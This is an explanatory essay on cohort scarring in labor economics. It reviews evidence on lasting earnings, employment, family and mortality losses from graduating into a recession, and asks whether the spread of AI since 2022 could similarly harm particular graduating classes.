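# Graduating into an AI capability jump: could lasting losses fall on particular classes?

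## What does it mean for a graduating class to be scarred?

In labor economics, scarring is a loss of earnings, employment or wellbeing that outlasts the shock that caused it. A graduating class, or entry cohort, is everyone who leaves education and starts looking for career work in the same year. Cohort scarring is the lasting loss a class suffers because of the year it entered work, measured against classes that entered earlier or later. Most of what economists know about it comes from recessions. Till von Wachter reviewed that research in *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults* and put the typical loss at 10 to 15 percent of earnings at the start, fading over ten to fifteen years. Whether rapid progress in artificial intelligence could do something similar to a few classes is a newer question.

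Suppose two friends take the same degree at the same university, one finishing in June 2022 and the other in June 2024. In June 2022, US employers made new hires equal to 4.3 percent of all jobs. In June 2024 the figure was 3.3 percent, nearly a quarter lower, according to the federal data in the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. Between those dates, ChatGPT came out, in November 2022, and the hiring boom that followed the pandemic ended. The younger friend might well have a worse first year, but she is scarred only if the gap lasts much longer, for example if she earns less in 2032, eight years into her career, than the older friend earned in 2030.

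### Measuring a scar

To make that comparison economists start from the experience profile, the typical path of earnings by years since leaving education. It climbs steeply for about a decade and then flattens. A scar is a lasting departure from that path, and von Wachter gives the equation that most studies use, in one form or another, to look for it:

y = α + γₑ + βₑU + θₜ + λₛ + ε

Here y is a person's earnings, usually in logarithms, e is the number of years since entry, and U is the unemployment rate in the state s and year t in which the person entered. The γ terms give the usual path of earnings over those years. Each β is the change in earnings, e years after entry, for each extra percentage point of unemployment at entry. A bad start leaves a scar if β is still negative in the eighth year, but not if it is negative in the first year and zero from then on.

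The other terms matter for applying the method to AI. θ absorbs whatever happened to the whole country in a given year, and λ absorbs whatever is always true of a given state, so the estimate comes from states where unemployment rose more or less than it did nationally. Recessions create many such differences, but a technology that reaches every state in the same month creates far fewer, so researchers have to compare occupations or age groups instead, which brings its own difficulties.

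Measuring by class has a big advantage over an older approach, which followed people who lost a job or went without one when young. Those people often earned less years later, but whatever left someone without a job at 22 may also hold down their pay at 32. The year of graduation depends much less on the person. Some students do stay in college longer or move to another state when hiring is weak, so the more careful studies assign each person the year and place in which they would normally have entered the job market.

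### Why newcomers take the blow

Most of the growth in pay over a career comes in the early years. According to von Wachter, average wages rise by about 60 percent over the first ten years, and average earnings rise by about 100 percent because people also work more. After that, growth slows considerably.

Much of early-career wage growth comes from changing employers. Topel and Ward (1992), in *Job Mobility and the Careers of Young Men*, found that a typical young American man held seven jobs in his first ten years, about two thirds of his career total, and that moves between jobs produced at least a third of his wage growth in that decade. Younger generations seem to move less. Yankow, in *The Effect of Cumulative Job Mobility on Early-Career Wage Development*, counted an average of 5.2 jobs in the first decade among Americans he followed from 1997 to 2017, only 3.7 of them full-time. Nearly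 40 percent of the jobs still came in the first two years. Yankow estimated that a man who changed jobs early and then settled started with wages about 7 percent below those of a man who never moved, but finished the decade about 3 percent above. A graduate who spends those first two years in a market with little hiring misses the period when changing jobs pays best.

Employers often find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. In the Economic Policy Institute's series, the monthly hires rate fell from 3.7 percent in December 2007 to 2.8 percent in June 2009, the span of the Great Recession, while the rate at which people left their jobs fell from 3.6 to 3.2 percent. The second rate combines layoffs, which rose, with resignations, which fell by more. The period between the two friends' graduations looks similar in this one respect, with hiring down a full point and departures down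 0.8. An incumbent, meaning a worker already established in an occupation when a shock arrives, can sit out a hiring freeze, but someone without a job needs a vacancy, and each incumbent who stays put leaves one fewer for newcomers.

The cut in hiring also falls mostly on people with little experience. *Why Don't Firms Hire Young Workers During Recessions?* (Forsythe, 2021) compares American states where unemployment moved differently, using monthly survey data on workers from 1994 to 2016. On average, firms hired 7.7 percent of workers with up to ten years' potential experience each month. When a state's unemployment rate was five percentage points higher, that share was 1.7 points lower. For workers with more experience, the drop was at most 0.18 points, from an average of 2.6 percent.

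Forsythe found that even within narrowly defined industries and occupations, the average new hire became more experienced as unemployment rose, so the pattern isn't just a result of recessions hitting the industries that employ the young. She also couldn't explain it by young people giving up their job search. The remaining explanation is how firms choose whom to hire. In her model, firms hire whoever applies when they have few applicants per vacancy, but hold out for experienced workers when they have many. A college degree reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Créchet, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Why don't Firms Hire Young Workers during Recessions?*, rebuilt her dataset and reproduced the key results.

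### A dip, a step or a slide

All of this explains why newcomers suffer more than incumbents, but whether one class of newcomers suffers more than the next depends on how the shock unfolds. Entry-level hiring can dip and recover, fall and stay down, or fall a little further with each class. The invented figures below show average starting pay for six classes in each case, with the class of 2022 set at 100.

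| Class of | Temporary dip | Permanent step down | Gradual slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2023 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| 2024 | 90 | 90 | 96 |
| 2025 | 90 | 90 | 94 |
| 2026 | 100 | 90 | 92 |
| 2027 | 100 | 90 | 90 |

Only the dip produces classes that start worse off than the classes before and after them. Recessions are the usual example. Schwandt and von Wachter (2023), in *Life-Cycle Impacts of Graduating in a Recession*, calculate that 46 million prime-age American workers in 2019, 30 percent of the total, had entered the labor market in a recession year. When hiring recovers, the people who missed out may not benefit. Forsythe told the University of Illinois news bureau that the market for new lawyers collapsed during the Great Recession, and that once it recovered, firms preferred fresh graduates to those who had graduated in the slump and found no job. A short dip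 may do less harm. Young people's employment recovered unusually fast after the first Covid shock, and Forsythe (2022), in *Youth Hiring and Labor Market Tightness*, suggested that the scars from it might therefore be milder.

A step down draws a line between everyone before it and everyone after. Rothstein (2023), in *The Lost Generation?*, found one among American college graduates. He confirmed ordinary scarring from the Great Recession, including wage losses that faded by the early thirties, but he also found that graduates' employment rates broke downward at around the class that entered in 2005 and then showed no sign of recovering. Scarring could not account for the poor employment of the later classes, because they had missed the recession. (The *Journal of Human Resources* issued a correction to Rothstein's article in July 2025, which is a reason not to lean hard on the exact year.)

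The gradual slide is the easiest to miss, because each class looks much like the one before it. In *Lifetime Earnings in the United States over Six Decades*, Guvenen, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) grouped workers by the year they turned 25. Median pay at that age fell from $33,300 for the men of 1967 to $29,000 for the men of 1983, in 2013 dollars, an average drop of less than $300 per class. The later men never caught up, and the 1983 group's median lifetime earnings were 10 to 19 percent lower than the 1967 group's, depending on the price index.

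A step can still scar a few classes if later ones adapt to it. Students, universities and employers need years to respond to a change in demand for skills, a delay known as the adjustment lag. The Carnegie Mellon graduate at the center of The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Congrats, new grads! Welcome to job market hell* (2026) began her degree in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and finished it in May 2026. Someone who enrolls now can take the change into account when choosing courses. If that helps, the classes that graduate during the lag end up worse off than those that graduated before the change and those that chose their courses after it. If it doesn't, all later classes share the loss, and none is scarred relative to the next.

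A dip and a step look the same at first, which makes them hard to tell apart in real time. The two columns in the table match exactly until 2026. Waiting a couple of years doesn't settle the question, because dips can last much longer than that. The twelve-month average of the US hires rate didn't regain its December 2007 level until January 2019. As of March 2026 that average was 3.3 percent and had barely changed in a year, so a third friend finishing the same degree that summer would have faced much the same job market as the friend who graduated in 2024.

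### Why AI raises the question

Capable language models spread from late 2022, and the work they do well overlaps with what firms have long given their newest white-collar staff, such as first drafts, summaries, routine code and background research. Economists measure this overlap with an AI exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. The score doesn't measure job loss, and it is the same for a trainee and a partner in the same occupation. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a theoretical account of how junior work feeds the supply of senior staff, assumes that AI displaces juniors more than seniors, but these scores cannot confirm that.

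Of the managers surveyed for *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), 31.3 percent expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years, 5.5 percent expected it to increase hiring, and 63 percent expected no difference. These are only expectations, and the evidence so far is disputed. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reported that recent American graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.7 percent in June 2026, against 4.1 percent for all workers. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in their unemployment that summer relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

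Economists differ over what kind of shock this is. Larry Katz of Harvard told The New York Times in June 2026 that the wider labor market was not in recession but was "clearly feeling like a recession for young college graduates", according to Entrepreneur's *How Today's Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years*. If he is right, the research on recessions is the natural guide. The same coverage features work by Lisa Kahn of the University of Rochester, who found that for people who left college around the slump of the early 1980s, losses widened again after about fifteen years. In his review, von Wachter is somewhat more hopeful about the early years. He reports that most classes recover within ten to fifteen years, though some fall behind again in middle age. Rothstein's results suggest a different comparison, because the employment problem he identified began well before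 ChatGPT and did not depend on graduating into a recession.

They also disagree about the cause. The Economic Policy Institute's analysts blame a general shortage of hiring, which they find across industries, not just in those most exposed to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford told OPB that AI is already affecting the labor market.

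## How much do people lose by graduating into a recession?

Katz thinks recent graduates are living through something like a recession. If so, past recessions suggest roughly how much they could lose. In the United States, a severe recession that raises unemployment by five percentage points costs college graduates about 5 percent of their earnings over their first ten years. Across all levels of education, the loss is nearly twice that share. Both estimates come from comparisons between states.

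### Comparing states and years

The standard equation estimates β, the effect of each point of unemployment at entry on earnings in a given later year. In an invented example, unemployment in 1982 is 10 percent in one state and 6 percent in another, and in 1989 it is 5 percent in both. Three years after entering work, the first state's class of 1982 earns 12 percent less than the second state's. For the class of 1989, the gap is only 4 percent.

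That 4 percent is the usual difference between the two states, λ. The other 8 percent goes with a four-point difference in unemployment, so β₃ is −0.02, a loss of 2 percent per point. The terms for experience and calendar year, γ and θ, cancel out because each comparison is between two classes that started in the same year. Doing the same for each year of experience gives a series of βs that shows how the loss shrinks until it disappears. Real studies do this for many states and years at once.

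The equation includes the unemployment rate at entry but not the rates afterwards, so each β includes the whole loss from starting in a bad year, including the effect of the high unemployment that usually follows. Von Wachter reports that when researchers add the later rates, the lasting loss still comes mainly from the rate at entry, although a long slump tends to prolong it.

Scaling the results up takes two more assumptions. The first is that losses grow in proportion to unemployment, which von Wachter says is roughly true in American and Canadian data. The second is that β, which comes only from differences between states, also applies to a slump that hits every state equally.

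### Who graduates when, and who goes missing

Comparing people who start work in bad years with those who start in good years gives a biased estimate of the loss if the two groups differ in other ways. If the most able students are better able to delay graduation or move to where the jobs are, the classes that enter in a slump will be weaker on average, and the lasting loss will be overestimated.

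Studies that follow individuals deal with this by using each person's starting age and the normal length of the course to predict when they should have graduated. They then use unemployment in the predicted year as an instrument for unemployment in the actual year, keeping only the part of the actual rate that the predicted rate can explain. A student's decision to delay doesn't affect that part.

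The big national surveys don't record when or where a person entered work, so Schwandt and von Wachter (2018), in *Unlucky Cohorts*, built a substitute from birthplace and birth year. For each group they average the unemployment rates its members would typically have met, weighting by where people born in that state usually live and by how long people of that age usually study. Their example is people born in California in 1980. It supposes that 20 percent have moved to Nevada by age 18 and 25 percent by age 22, and that 60 percent start work after high school and 40 percent after college. Their rate at entry is then:

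0.48 × California 1998 + 0.12 × Nevada 1998 + 0.30 × California 2002 + 0.10 × Nevada 2002

People don't choose their birthplace in response to a recession, so a measure based on birthplace avoids the problem. Schwandt and von Wachter compared it with a cruder measure, which assumes that people entered work in the state where they live now, in the year their age and schooling imply. The two measures gave very similar results, and Schwandt and von Wachter used the cruder one for most of their estimates because it allows finer detail.

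Neither measure corrects for differences in ability. Mansour (2009), in *The Career Effects of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy*, controlled for graduates' scores on the US armed forces' aptitude test. With that control, the estimated initial wage loss rose to about 5 percent, and it was still that large 12 to 15 years later. The increase implies that people who graduated in bad years scored somewhat higher than usual, so the simple comparison understates the lasting loss in his data.

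The usual regression also leaves out people who earn nothing all year, because it uses the logarithm of earnings and zero has no logarithm. Those are often the people a recession has hurt most. Researchers can assign them a small made-up income, work in dollars instead of logarithms, or study only people who have a job every year. Schwandt and von Wachter tried the made-up income and concluded that their main estimates were moderately too low. The problem is smaller for college graduates, most of whom work whatever the state of the economy.

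### The first ten years

Kahn's 2010 study used the National Longitudinal Survey to compare people who left college in bad times with people who left in good ones. Each extra percentage point of national unemployment was associated with a 6 to 7 percent loss in initial wages, and the loss was still statistically significant 15 years later, according to a summary by Peter Orszag, then the White House budget director, that appears in The New Republic's *What's the Cost of Graduating in 2009?*.

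Later estimates are much smaller. Philip Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) used Canadian administrative records linking workers to their employers to follow the classes of 1976 to 1995 for ten years. They found an initial loss of about 6 percent for a three-point rise in unemployment, and the loss faded to nothing over the decade. Altonji, Kahn and Speer (2016), in *Cashier or consultant?*, studied American college graduates from the classes of 1974 to 2011 and found an initial loss of about 10 percent in a large recession. Equitable Growth's *Are the advantages of a college degree declining?* defines a large recession as a four-point rise in unemployment.

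The initial loss per point of unemployment works out to 6 to 7 percent in Kahn's study, 2.5 percent in her study with Altonji and Speer, and 2 percent in Canada. The first figure would be expected to be smaller than the others, because it is for wages and they are for annual earnings, which also fall when people work fewer hours. One possible reason it is larger is that it uses national unemployment, which gives a single reading for each class, so anything else peculiar to the classes of the early 1980s could affect the estimate. Von Wachter also lists Kahn's paper among those that find an initial loss of about 10 percent when unemployment rises by four to five points, which is hard to reconcile with 6 to 7 percent per point. Given both problems, the lower figures are the safer guide.

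*Unlucky Cohorts* extends the question to people without degrees. It covers everyone who entered work in the United States between 1976 and 2015, using the annual March survey of household income. The figures below are the percentage of annual earnings lost for each additional percentage point of unemployment when people started work.

| Years since entry | All entrants | No high school diploma | High school | Some college | College degree |
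|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 4–5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 6–7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 8–10 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

College graduates lose about half as much as everyone else, and after the fifth year their loss in annual earnings is too small to distinguish statistically from zero. Their hourly wages, however, are still about 0.6 percent lower per point in years eight to ten. Among all entrants, about two thirds of the loss in the first three years comes from working fewer hours. People find work again fairly soon, but it pays less, and lower hourly pay accounts for two thirds of the later loss.

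The racial gap in losses is widest in the fourth and fifth years, when each added point of unemployment at entry lowers earnings by 4.0 percent for nonwhite entrants and 2.3 percent for white entrants. Hourly wages fall by similar amounts for both groups, so most of the gap comes from weeks out of work. Men lose more than women at first, 4.3 percent against 3.2 percent, but their losses later converge.

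A recession also costs new entrants more than it costs people already at work. Von Wachter compares the 3.8 percent loss for new entrants with older estimates for workers in general, which imply that annual earnings fall about 2 percent for each point that unemployment rises. Oreopoulos and his colleagues found that high unemployment in the year of graduation did Canadian graduates substantially more harm than high unemployment later.

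Losses also depend on field of study. Altonji and colleagues found that people with degrees in high-paying subjects lost less than other graduates, so recessions widened the pay gap between subjects. Most of these effects faded over the first seven years. In Canada, graduates whose college, subject and type of degree predicted the highest earnings had only short-term losses, while some of those with the lowest predicted earnings never caught up. Elite graduates can be affected too. Von Wachter cites work by Paul Oyer finding that Stanford MBAs who graduated in a bad year were much less likely to go into investment banking, and that economists who finished their doctorates in a bad year were less likely to get academic jobs. Both differences were permanent.

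Studies from other countries don't fully agree on whose losses last longest. IZA World of Labor's *Do youths graduating in a recession incur permanent losses?*, a review of several countries, concludes that less educated entrants lose a lot at first but recover quickly, while highly educated entrants have moderate but lasting losses, especially where the law makes dismissal difficult. That is nearly the reverse of the American pattern, and it differs from von Wachter's reading of the foreign studies, in which less skilled workers do worse. In Australia, graduates who enter work when youth unemployment is five points above average earn about 8 percent less at first and 3.5 percent less later, according to Borland's *Scarring effects* (2020). Per point of unemployment, that is close to the American and Canadian figures, but youth unemployment swings more than the overall rate, so a one-point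 rise in it is a smaller shock.

### Adding up the loss

The simplest way to total the loss is to add up the yearly percentages. For a college graduate, the table above gives 3 × 1.8 + 2 × 1.4 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.6, or 10.6 percent of one year's pay over ten years, for each percentage-point rise in unemployment. For a five-point rise, the loss is 53 percent of one year's pay.

This is too high. The biggest percentage losses come in the first few years, when pay is lowest, so they amount to fewer dollars than the same percentages would later. A dollar lost in ten years is also worth less than a dollar lost today. Von Wachter's review accounts for both by calculating the present value of earnings, discounting later years at 5 percent a year. It takes people who entered the labor market in 1995, a boom year, as the lucky class, and calculates what a five-point rise in unemployment would have cost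 them over their first ten years, in 2019 dollars.

| Entrants | Loss | Share of ten years' earnings | Share of one year's average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $29,778 | 9.6% | 75% |
| No high school diploma | $21,102 | 12.8% | 101% |
| High school | $23,861 | 10.9% | 85% |
| Some college | $25,667 | 9.7% | 76% |
| College degree | $23,588 | 5.0% | 39% |

A college graduate who graduates into a recession loses about 5 percent of a decade's earnings, or some 40 percent of a year's pay. For these numbers, the table in von Wachter's review is more reliable than its concluding section, which gives the average unlucky college graduate the figures for all entrants (a loss of about 10 percent, or three quarters of a year's pay) and then says in the next sentence that college graduates lose about 5 percent.

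The groups differ much less in dollar losses than in percentage losses. High school dropouts and college graduates both lose between $21,000 and $24,000, but dropouts have far lower incomes. The dollar loss in the all-entrant row is larger than that of any education group, which is impossible for a true average. It probably comes from applying an estimate for all workers together to their average pay, so I would treat it as approximate.

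Over fifteen years, the college graduate's loss shrinks to $19,812, or 2.8 percent, because by then those who graduated into a recession earn slightly more than those who didn't. For all entrants, the loss grows slightly, to $31,862.

Other estimates for college graduates are lower still. Equitable Growth's account of the work by Altonji and his colleagues puts the average loss at 1.8 percent a year over ten years for a four-point rise in unemployment. Adding up the yearly losses gives 18 percent of a year's pay, compared with about 42 percent in *Unlucky Cohorts*. The two studies' estimates are fairly close for the first year but differ in how quickly the loss fades.

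Schwandt and von Wachter found that when unemployment rose by three percentage points, new entrants' household income fell by about half as much in total as their own earnings. Food stamps made up part of the loss, although new entrants rarely qualify for unemployment insurance. More entrants lived with their parents for the first four or five years. Poverty still rose for up to six years, except among people who had been to college.

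Another way to value the loss is to see what people would pay to avoid it. Mark Borgschulte and Paco Martorell studied American soldiers deciding whether to reenlist or return to civilian life. According to von Wachter's summary, the soldiers were willing to give up 5 to 7.5 percent of their earnings to avoid a recession that raised unemployment by five points. That suggests benefits and extra free time would make up for less than a third of their lost earnings.

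### The Great Recession

Fewer than 20 percent of the class of 2009 had a job offer when they graduated, compared with more than half of the class of 2007, according to National Association of Colleges and Employers figures reported by The New Republic. Altonji and colleagues found that these graduates' early earnings losses were much larger than past patterns and the size of the recession predicted. They attribute part of this to demand for college graduates having become more than twice as sensitive to the business cycle. Choosing a high-paying subject also protected people less than it had before.

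Rothstein separates losses that look like ordinary scarring from other losses. In the 2020 working-paper version of his study, he used monthly surveys from 1979 to 2019 to track American college graduates aged 22 to 40. He split their employment rates and wages into effects of age, calendar year and graduating class. The class effect is the difference between classes that remains after accounting for age and calendar year.

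These three effects can't be separated without an assumption, because a person's age and the current year together determine their year of entry. Rothstein assumed that the classes of 1984 and 2000 were alike, which makes the long-run trend across classes arbitrary. His main results are about breaks in the trend, which don't depend on this assumption.

He found the familiar scarring in wages. Each percentage point of unemployment at entry lowered hourly pay by about 1.1 percent at ages 22 and 23 and by 0.4 percent in the later twenties, but had no measurable effect at 30 and 31. The class of 2009 earned about 2 percent less than the trend, and past scarring accounts for all of that gap.

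Each additional percentage point of unemployment at entry initially appeared to lower graduates' employment rates by 0.7 percentage points at ages 22 and 23. But a weak job market in any year hurts young people more than older workers, whatever the market was like when they entered. When Rothstein accounted for both effects in the same regression, the early employment losses were mostly associated with current unemployment, and the wage losses with unemployment at entry. For a class only a few years out of college, a low employment rate is therefore weak evidence of lasting harm from entering a bad market, and low hourly wages are somewhat better evidence.

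A small part of the employment loss was permanent. Each additional percentage point of unemployment when a class entered the job market lowered its employment rate by about 0.07 percentage points in every year up to age 40, where the data end. Most studies miss this effect because they control for lasting differences between classes. The effect is still too small to explain the fall in employment rates among the classes of 2009 to 2012. Projections from earlier recessions account for only about half of that fall, and the rest is part of a decline that began with the class of around 2005.

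This also fits Altonji and his colleagues' finding, because annual earnings fall when fewer people find steady work, even if hourly wages are as expected.

A comparison by age gives a similar result. Equitable Growth's *OK boomer* describes research by Rinz, who followed workers before, during and after the recession. He found that younger millennials missed out on the recovery while other age groups largely recovered. He attributes part of this to longer-run changes such as growing pay gaps between firms, so his results reflect more than the effect of starting work in a weak job market.

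### What returns in middle age

Most studies stop after ten or fifteen years, when the loss has faded. In *Socio-Economic Decline and Death*, Schwandt and von Wachter (2020) followed Americans born between 1960 and 1967, who entered work before, during and after the 1982 recession, until they were about 50. The surveys and death certificates they used don't track individuals over time, so they compared groups by state and year of birth, using the weighted unemployment rate from their earlier paper.

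Earnings recovered within about ten years, but the gap reopened 15 to 20 years after entry and stayed at about 1 percent of earnings per point of unemployment through the end of the data. Unemployment was 3.9 points higher in 1982, so the loss in middle age comes to about 4 or 5 percent a year. Kahn had found the same for college graduates, and this study shows it for people without degrees too. People who entered the job market when unemployment was high had lower hourly wages, worked fewer hours a week, and were more likely to receive disability benefits.

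At 19 and 20, people who started work in a recession were slightly less likely to die than people who started in better years, because recessions reduce fatal accidents. For the next fifteen years or so there was no difference. In their late thirties, their death rate began to rise above that of the other group. By age 49, each extra percentage point of unemployment at entry was associated with about one extra death a year per 10,000 people, compared with a normal rate of about 31 per 10,000 at ages 46 to 49.

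The extra deaths came from heart disease, liver disease, lung cancer and drug overdoses. Schwandt and von Wachter found no long-term effect on suicide, accidents or other cancers. That pattern suggests a change in how people lived, such as more smoking and drinking. It also counts against the idea that states with the worst unemployment simply had sicker people. The result held when the researchers controlled for regional trends, the decline of manufacturing and unemployment in later years.

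In a summary of their work, Schwandt and von Wachter say that entering the labor market with unemployment as high as in 1982 would shorten life expectancy by six to nine months if the effect lasts to the end of people's lives, but by only 0.6 months if it stops at 49. They think it is more likely to continue, since it was still growing when the data ended, but most of the six to nine months is a projection.

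People who entered the labor market in a bad year were also a little more likely to marry and have children in their mid-twenties, perhaps because they had less of a career to put on hold. Their divorces then rose. For those who entered after a typical three-point rise in unemployment, the marriage rate in middle age was about 2 percent below average and the divorce rate about 5 percent above it.

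They were also less likely to have children at home. The surveys count only children who live in the household, so some of the difference could reflect custody arrangements after a divorce. But earlier work by Schwandt and Janet Currie found that women who faced high unemployment rates in their early twenties had fewer children in total by age 40, so part of it probably reflects fewer births.

The early rise in marriage is less certain. In *Unlucky Cohorts*, which covers classes up to 2015, the same two economists found no effect on marriage or childbearing in the first fifteen years. The later study covers only people who came of age around 1982, and its early rise in marriage appears among white entrants but not nonwhite ones. The pattern also differs by education, as college-educated entrants had fewer children in the long run but no lasting rise in divorce.

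Women and nonwhite entrants responded by working more in middle age, so their earnings losses were smaller. They also had larger increases in deaths from heart, liver and lung disease. Schwandt and von Wachter suggest that the extra work may have damaged their health, though they can't establish this from their data. Marriage offered less protection than it usually does against one person's bad luck, because people tend to marry someone of about the same age. Unlucky entrants' spouses had often started work in the same slump, and their earnings fell behind in middle age too.

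All of the evidence on middle age comes from people who started work around a single recession. State unemployment data begin in 1976, so researchers can't use them to study earlier classes. Someone who left college at 22 in 2009 is only now approaching 40, about the age at which the extra deaths began to appear.

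## Why does a bad start last so long?

Most college graduates who start out in a slump find work fairly soon, so it isn't obvious why their earnings losses take about ten years to fade. Economists have two standard explanations of why pay rises early in a career, and neither accounts for a loss that lasts so long.

One explanation is that people learn by working, so long unemployment could lower later pay. But that can't explain the losses of graduates who were never out of work for long. The other explanation is job search. Workers keep receiving offers and accept the better ones, so a bad first job matters only until a better one turns up. Von Wachter reports that, at the usual rate of offers, an unlucky class should recover in three or four years.

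Models that come closer to ten years add some reason why lost time is hard to make up.

### Climbing to a better employer

Oreopoulos and his colleagues based their model on the Canadian graduates they had studied. Those who graduated in a bad year started at smaller, lower-paying firms than other graduates. For about five years they changed jobs more often than usual, and the gap in employer quality closed. Their earnings then kept recovering while they stayed with the same employer.

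The model has high-wage and low-wage firms, and more and less skilled workers. People can raise their pay by moving to a high-wage firm, or by staying at any firm and learning skills that are useful only there. In a slump, high-wage firms have fewer openings for one period. Some graduates who would have started at a high-wage firm start at a low-wage one instead and keep searching. By the time they move to a high-wage firm, their luckier classmates have several years' experience at one.

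An invented example shows how this prolongs the loss. Suppose a high-wage firm pays new hires $50,000 and a low-wage firm pays them $38,000, and both give raises of $2,000 a year for eight years and then stop. One graduate joins the high-wage firm immediately, and another joins it after four years at the low-wage firm.

| Years since graduating | Joined at once | Joined after four years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
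| 0 | $50,000 | $38,000 | $12,000 |
| 2 | $54,000 | $42,000 | $12,000 |
| 4 | $58,000 | $50,000 | $8,000 |
| 8 | $66,000 | $58,000 | $8,000 |
| 10 | $66,000 | $62,000 | $4,000 |
| 12 | $66,000 | $66,000 | $0 |

Changing employer closes only a third of the pay gap. The rest remains until the luckier graduate stops getting raises, so four years at the worse firm lead to twelve years of lower pay.

The model assumes that searching gets harder with each year of work, so some people in it never make the move. Von Wachter, who helped build the model, suggests that marriage, children and buying a home make it harder to switch jobs. More skilled workers get offers faster, so most of them move before this matters. The model predicts the pattern seen in Canada, where some of the weakest graduates never caught up and the strongest recovered about as fast as the simple search model implies. But its assumptions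 were chosen with these results in mind, so the match is weak evidence for the model.

Spanish data offer a more independent test of whether the first employer matters. Arellano-Bover (2020), in *Career Consequences of Firm Heterogeneity for Young Workers*, used social security records for people who started work between 1985 and 2003. People who get jobs at large firms may be more able, so the study used chance differences in when and where large firms were hiring. When a few large firms in a region hired heavily, people who finished their education there that year were more likely to start at a large firm, whatever their ability. The comparison held regional unemployment constant.

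Starting at a firm twice as large raised lifetime income by about 9 percent. By age 35, 93 percent of the workers had left their first employer, but those who had started at larger firms still had higher incomes. They also tended to work for larger firms later, which fits the idea that workers climb a ladder from firm to firm. The benefit persisted even for people who had been unemployed between their first and second jobs. People who become unemployed lose their place on the ladder but keep most of their skills, so this suggests that large firms also teach more. A year's experience at one of the largest firms raised later pay by about 2.5 percentage points more than a year elsewhere. Arellano-Bover emphasizes learning in the version published in 2024.

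Even so, Arellano-Bover estimates that smaller first employers explain only 7 to 15 percent of what Spaniards lose by starting work in a recession. The 9 percent estimate may also be too high for college graduates, because it mostly reflects people whose first job depended heavily on who was hiring, and they tended to be less educated and from less urban areas. Size is also a rough guide to a firm's quality. In other joint work, Arellano-Bover found that a firm's observable characteristics only mildly predict how much people learn there. Much of the loss probably has other causes, such as the kind of work people start in.

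### Moving to where the jobs are

If the problem is a shortage of good offers, looking in more places should help. Wozniak found in *Educational Differences in the Migration Responses of Young Workers* that young college graduates were two to five times more likely than less educated workers to live in a state where labor demand was high when they started work. Von Wachter cites her research as evidence that moving speeds up recovery for graduates, but not for people with less education.

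Wozniak's published results make it harder to say how much moving helps. *Are College Graduates More Responsive to Distant Labor Market Opportunities?* (2010) used three decades of US census data and again found that graduates responded far more than less educated workers to changes in demand. But several years later, a weak start had lowered graduates' wages by at least as much as less educated workers' wages. The graduates who moved might have lost even more by staying. This doesn't contradict Schwandt and von Wachter's finding that graduates lose about half as much as others, because that finding is about annual earnings, which also depend on how much people work.

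### Learning the wrong job

Another possibility is that a worse first job teaches skills that are less useful in better jobs. *Enriching a Theory of Wage and Promotion Dynamics inside Firms* (Gibbons and Waldman, 2006) presents a model in which people build general skills that are useful anywhere and task-specific skills that raise their pay only in the job where they learned them. Firms create more high-level jobs when the economy is growing, so people who start work in a slump are more likely to begin in lower-level jobs.

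Suppose one accounting graduate becomes an auditor immediately, while another works as a bookkeeper for four years first. The bookkeeper's general skills improve, but when she becomes an auditor she has four years less practice at auditing, so she still earns less than the other graduate. The model predicts smaller losses for more educated people because they learn faster. It also predicts that moving to a better firm won't remove the loss if the new job needs skills the person hasn't been able to practice.

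Some evidence supports this. Von Wachter reports that unlucky college graduates start in lower-paying occupations and stay in them longer. It is unclear whether the unlucky MBAs and economists in Oyer's studies ended up in different careers because they lacked the right skills or because employers held their first jobs against them. Research on several European countries found that people who started work in a weak market had lower general skills for years afterwards. If that finding is right, a bad start does more damage than the model assumes, because general skills are the ones that should carry over to a better job.

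Both models could explain why the earnings gap reopens in middle age. People who joined their current employer or reached their current job level later than others have less experience there, so they may be more likely to lose their jobs in the next downturn or miss out on promotion. Nobody has yet shown that this happened to people who started work around 1982.

The pattern by type of worker isn't the same everywhere. *To Shape the Future* (Brunner and Kuhn, 2009) followed Austrian men with vocational training who started work between 1978 and 2000. On average, the effect of high unemployment on their wages shrank by about three quarters within five years. White-collar workers had large and lasting losses, while blue-collar workers had smaller ones that faded quickly. Brunner and Kuhn suspect that fixed salary scales and career ladders, which are more common in white-collar work, make the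 starting point matter for longer.

Another explanation, from Paul Beaudry and John DiNardo, is based on contracts. Employers raise their existing workers' pay in good times, when other firms might hire them away, but don't cut it in bad times. Someone who accepted low pay in a slump can negotiate a raise once the market improves. If this theory is right, workers' pay should depend on the best job market since they were hired, and Beaudry and DiNardo found that pattern in the United States. However, Genda, Kondo and Ohta (2007), in *Long-Term Effects of a Recession at Labor Market Entry*, cite research finding that in Japan the best market a class had experienced made no difference to its pay. They take this as a sign that Japanese workers have little freedom to change employers.

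### When employers hire only new graduates

Employers who can't observe ability directly may judge applicants by their first job. Von Wachter cites evidence that a poor first job hurts college graduates' chances, at least in the short run. But most unlucky graduates in North America move on to better employers, so the stigma can't be a very high barrier for the average graduate there, though the barrier has been much higher in Japan.

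Japanese employers clearly distinguish regular employees, who have permanent full-time contracts, from temporary and part-time staff. They fill most entry-level regular jobs with students about to graduate. High schools match their students with employers they have worked with for years, and college students usually start applying more than a year before they finish. In 1997, 80 percent of high school graduates and 91 percent of college graduates went straight into regular jobs. Courts made it hard to dismiss regular employees and expected firms to stop hiring before trying to do so, so slumps mainly hurt people who were about to start work.

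According to Genda and colleagues, the labor economist Ayako Kondo found that people who didn't get a regular job at graduation were 50 percent less likely to have one 5 to 15 years later. She used local differences in the number of vacancies to separate bad luck from low ability. She attributes the gap to employers assuming that people who missed out are less able on average.

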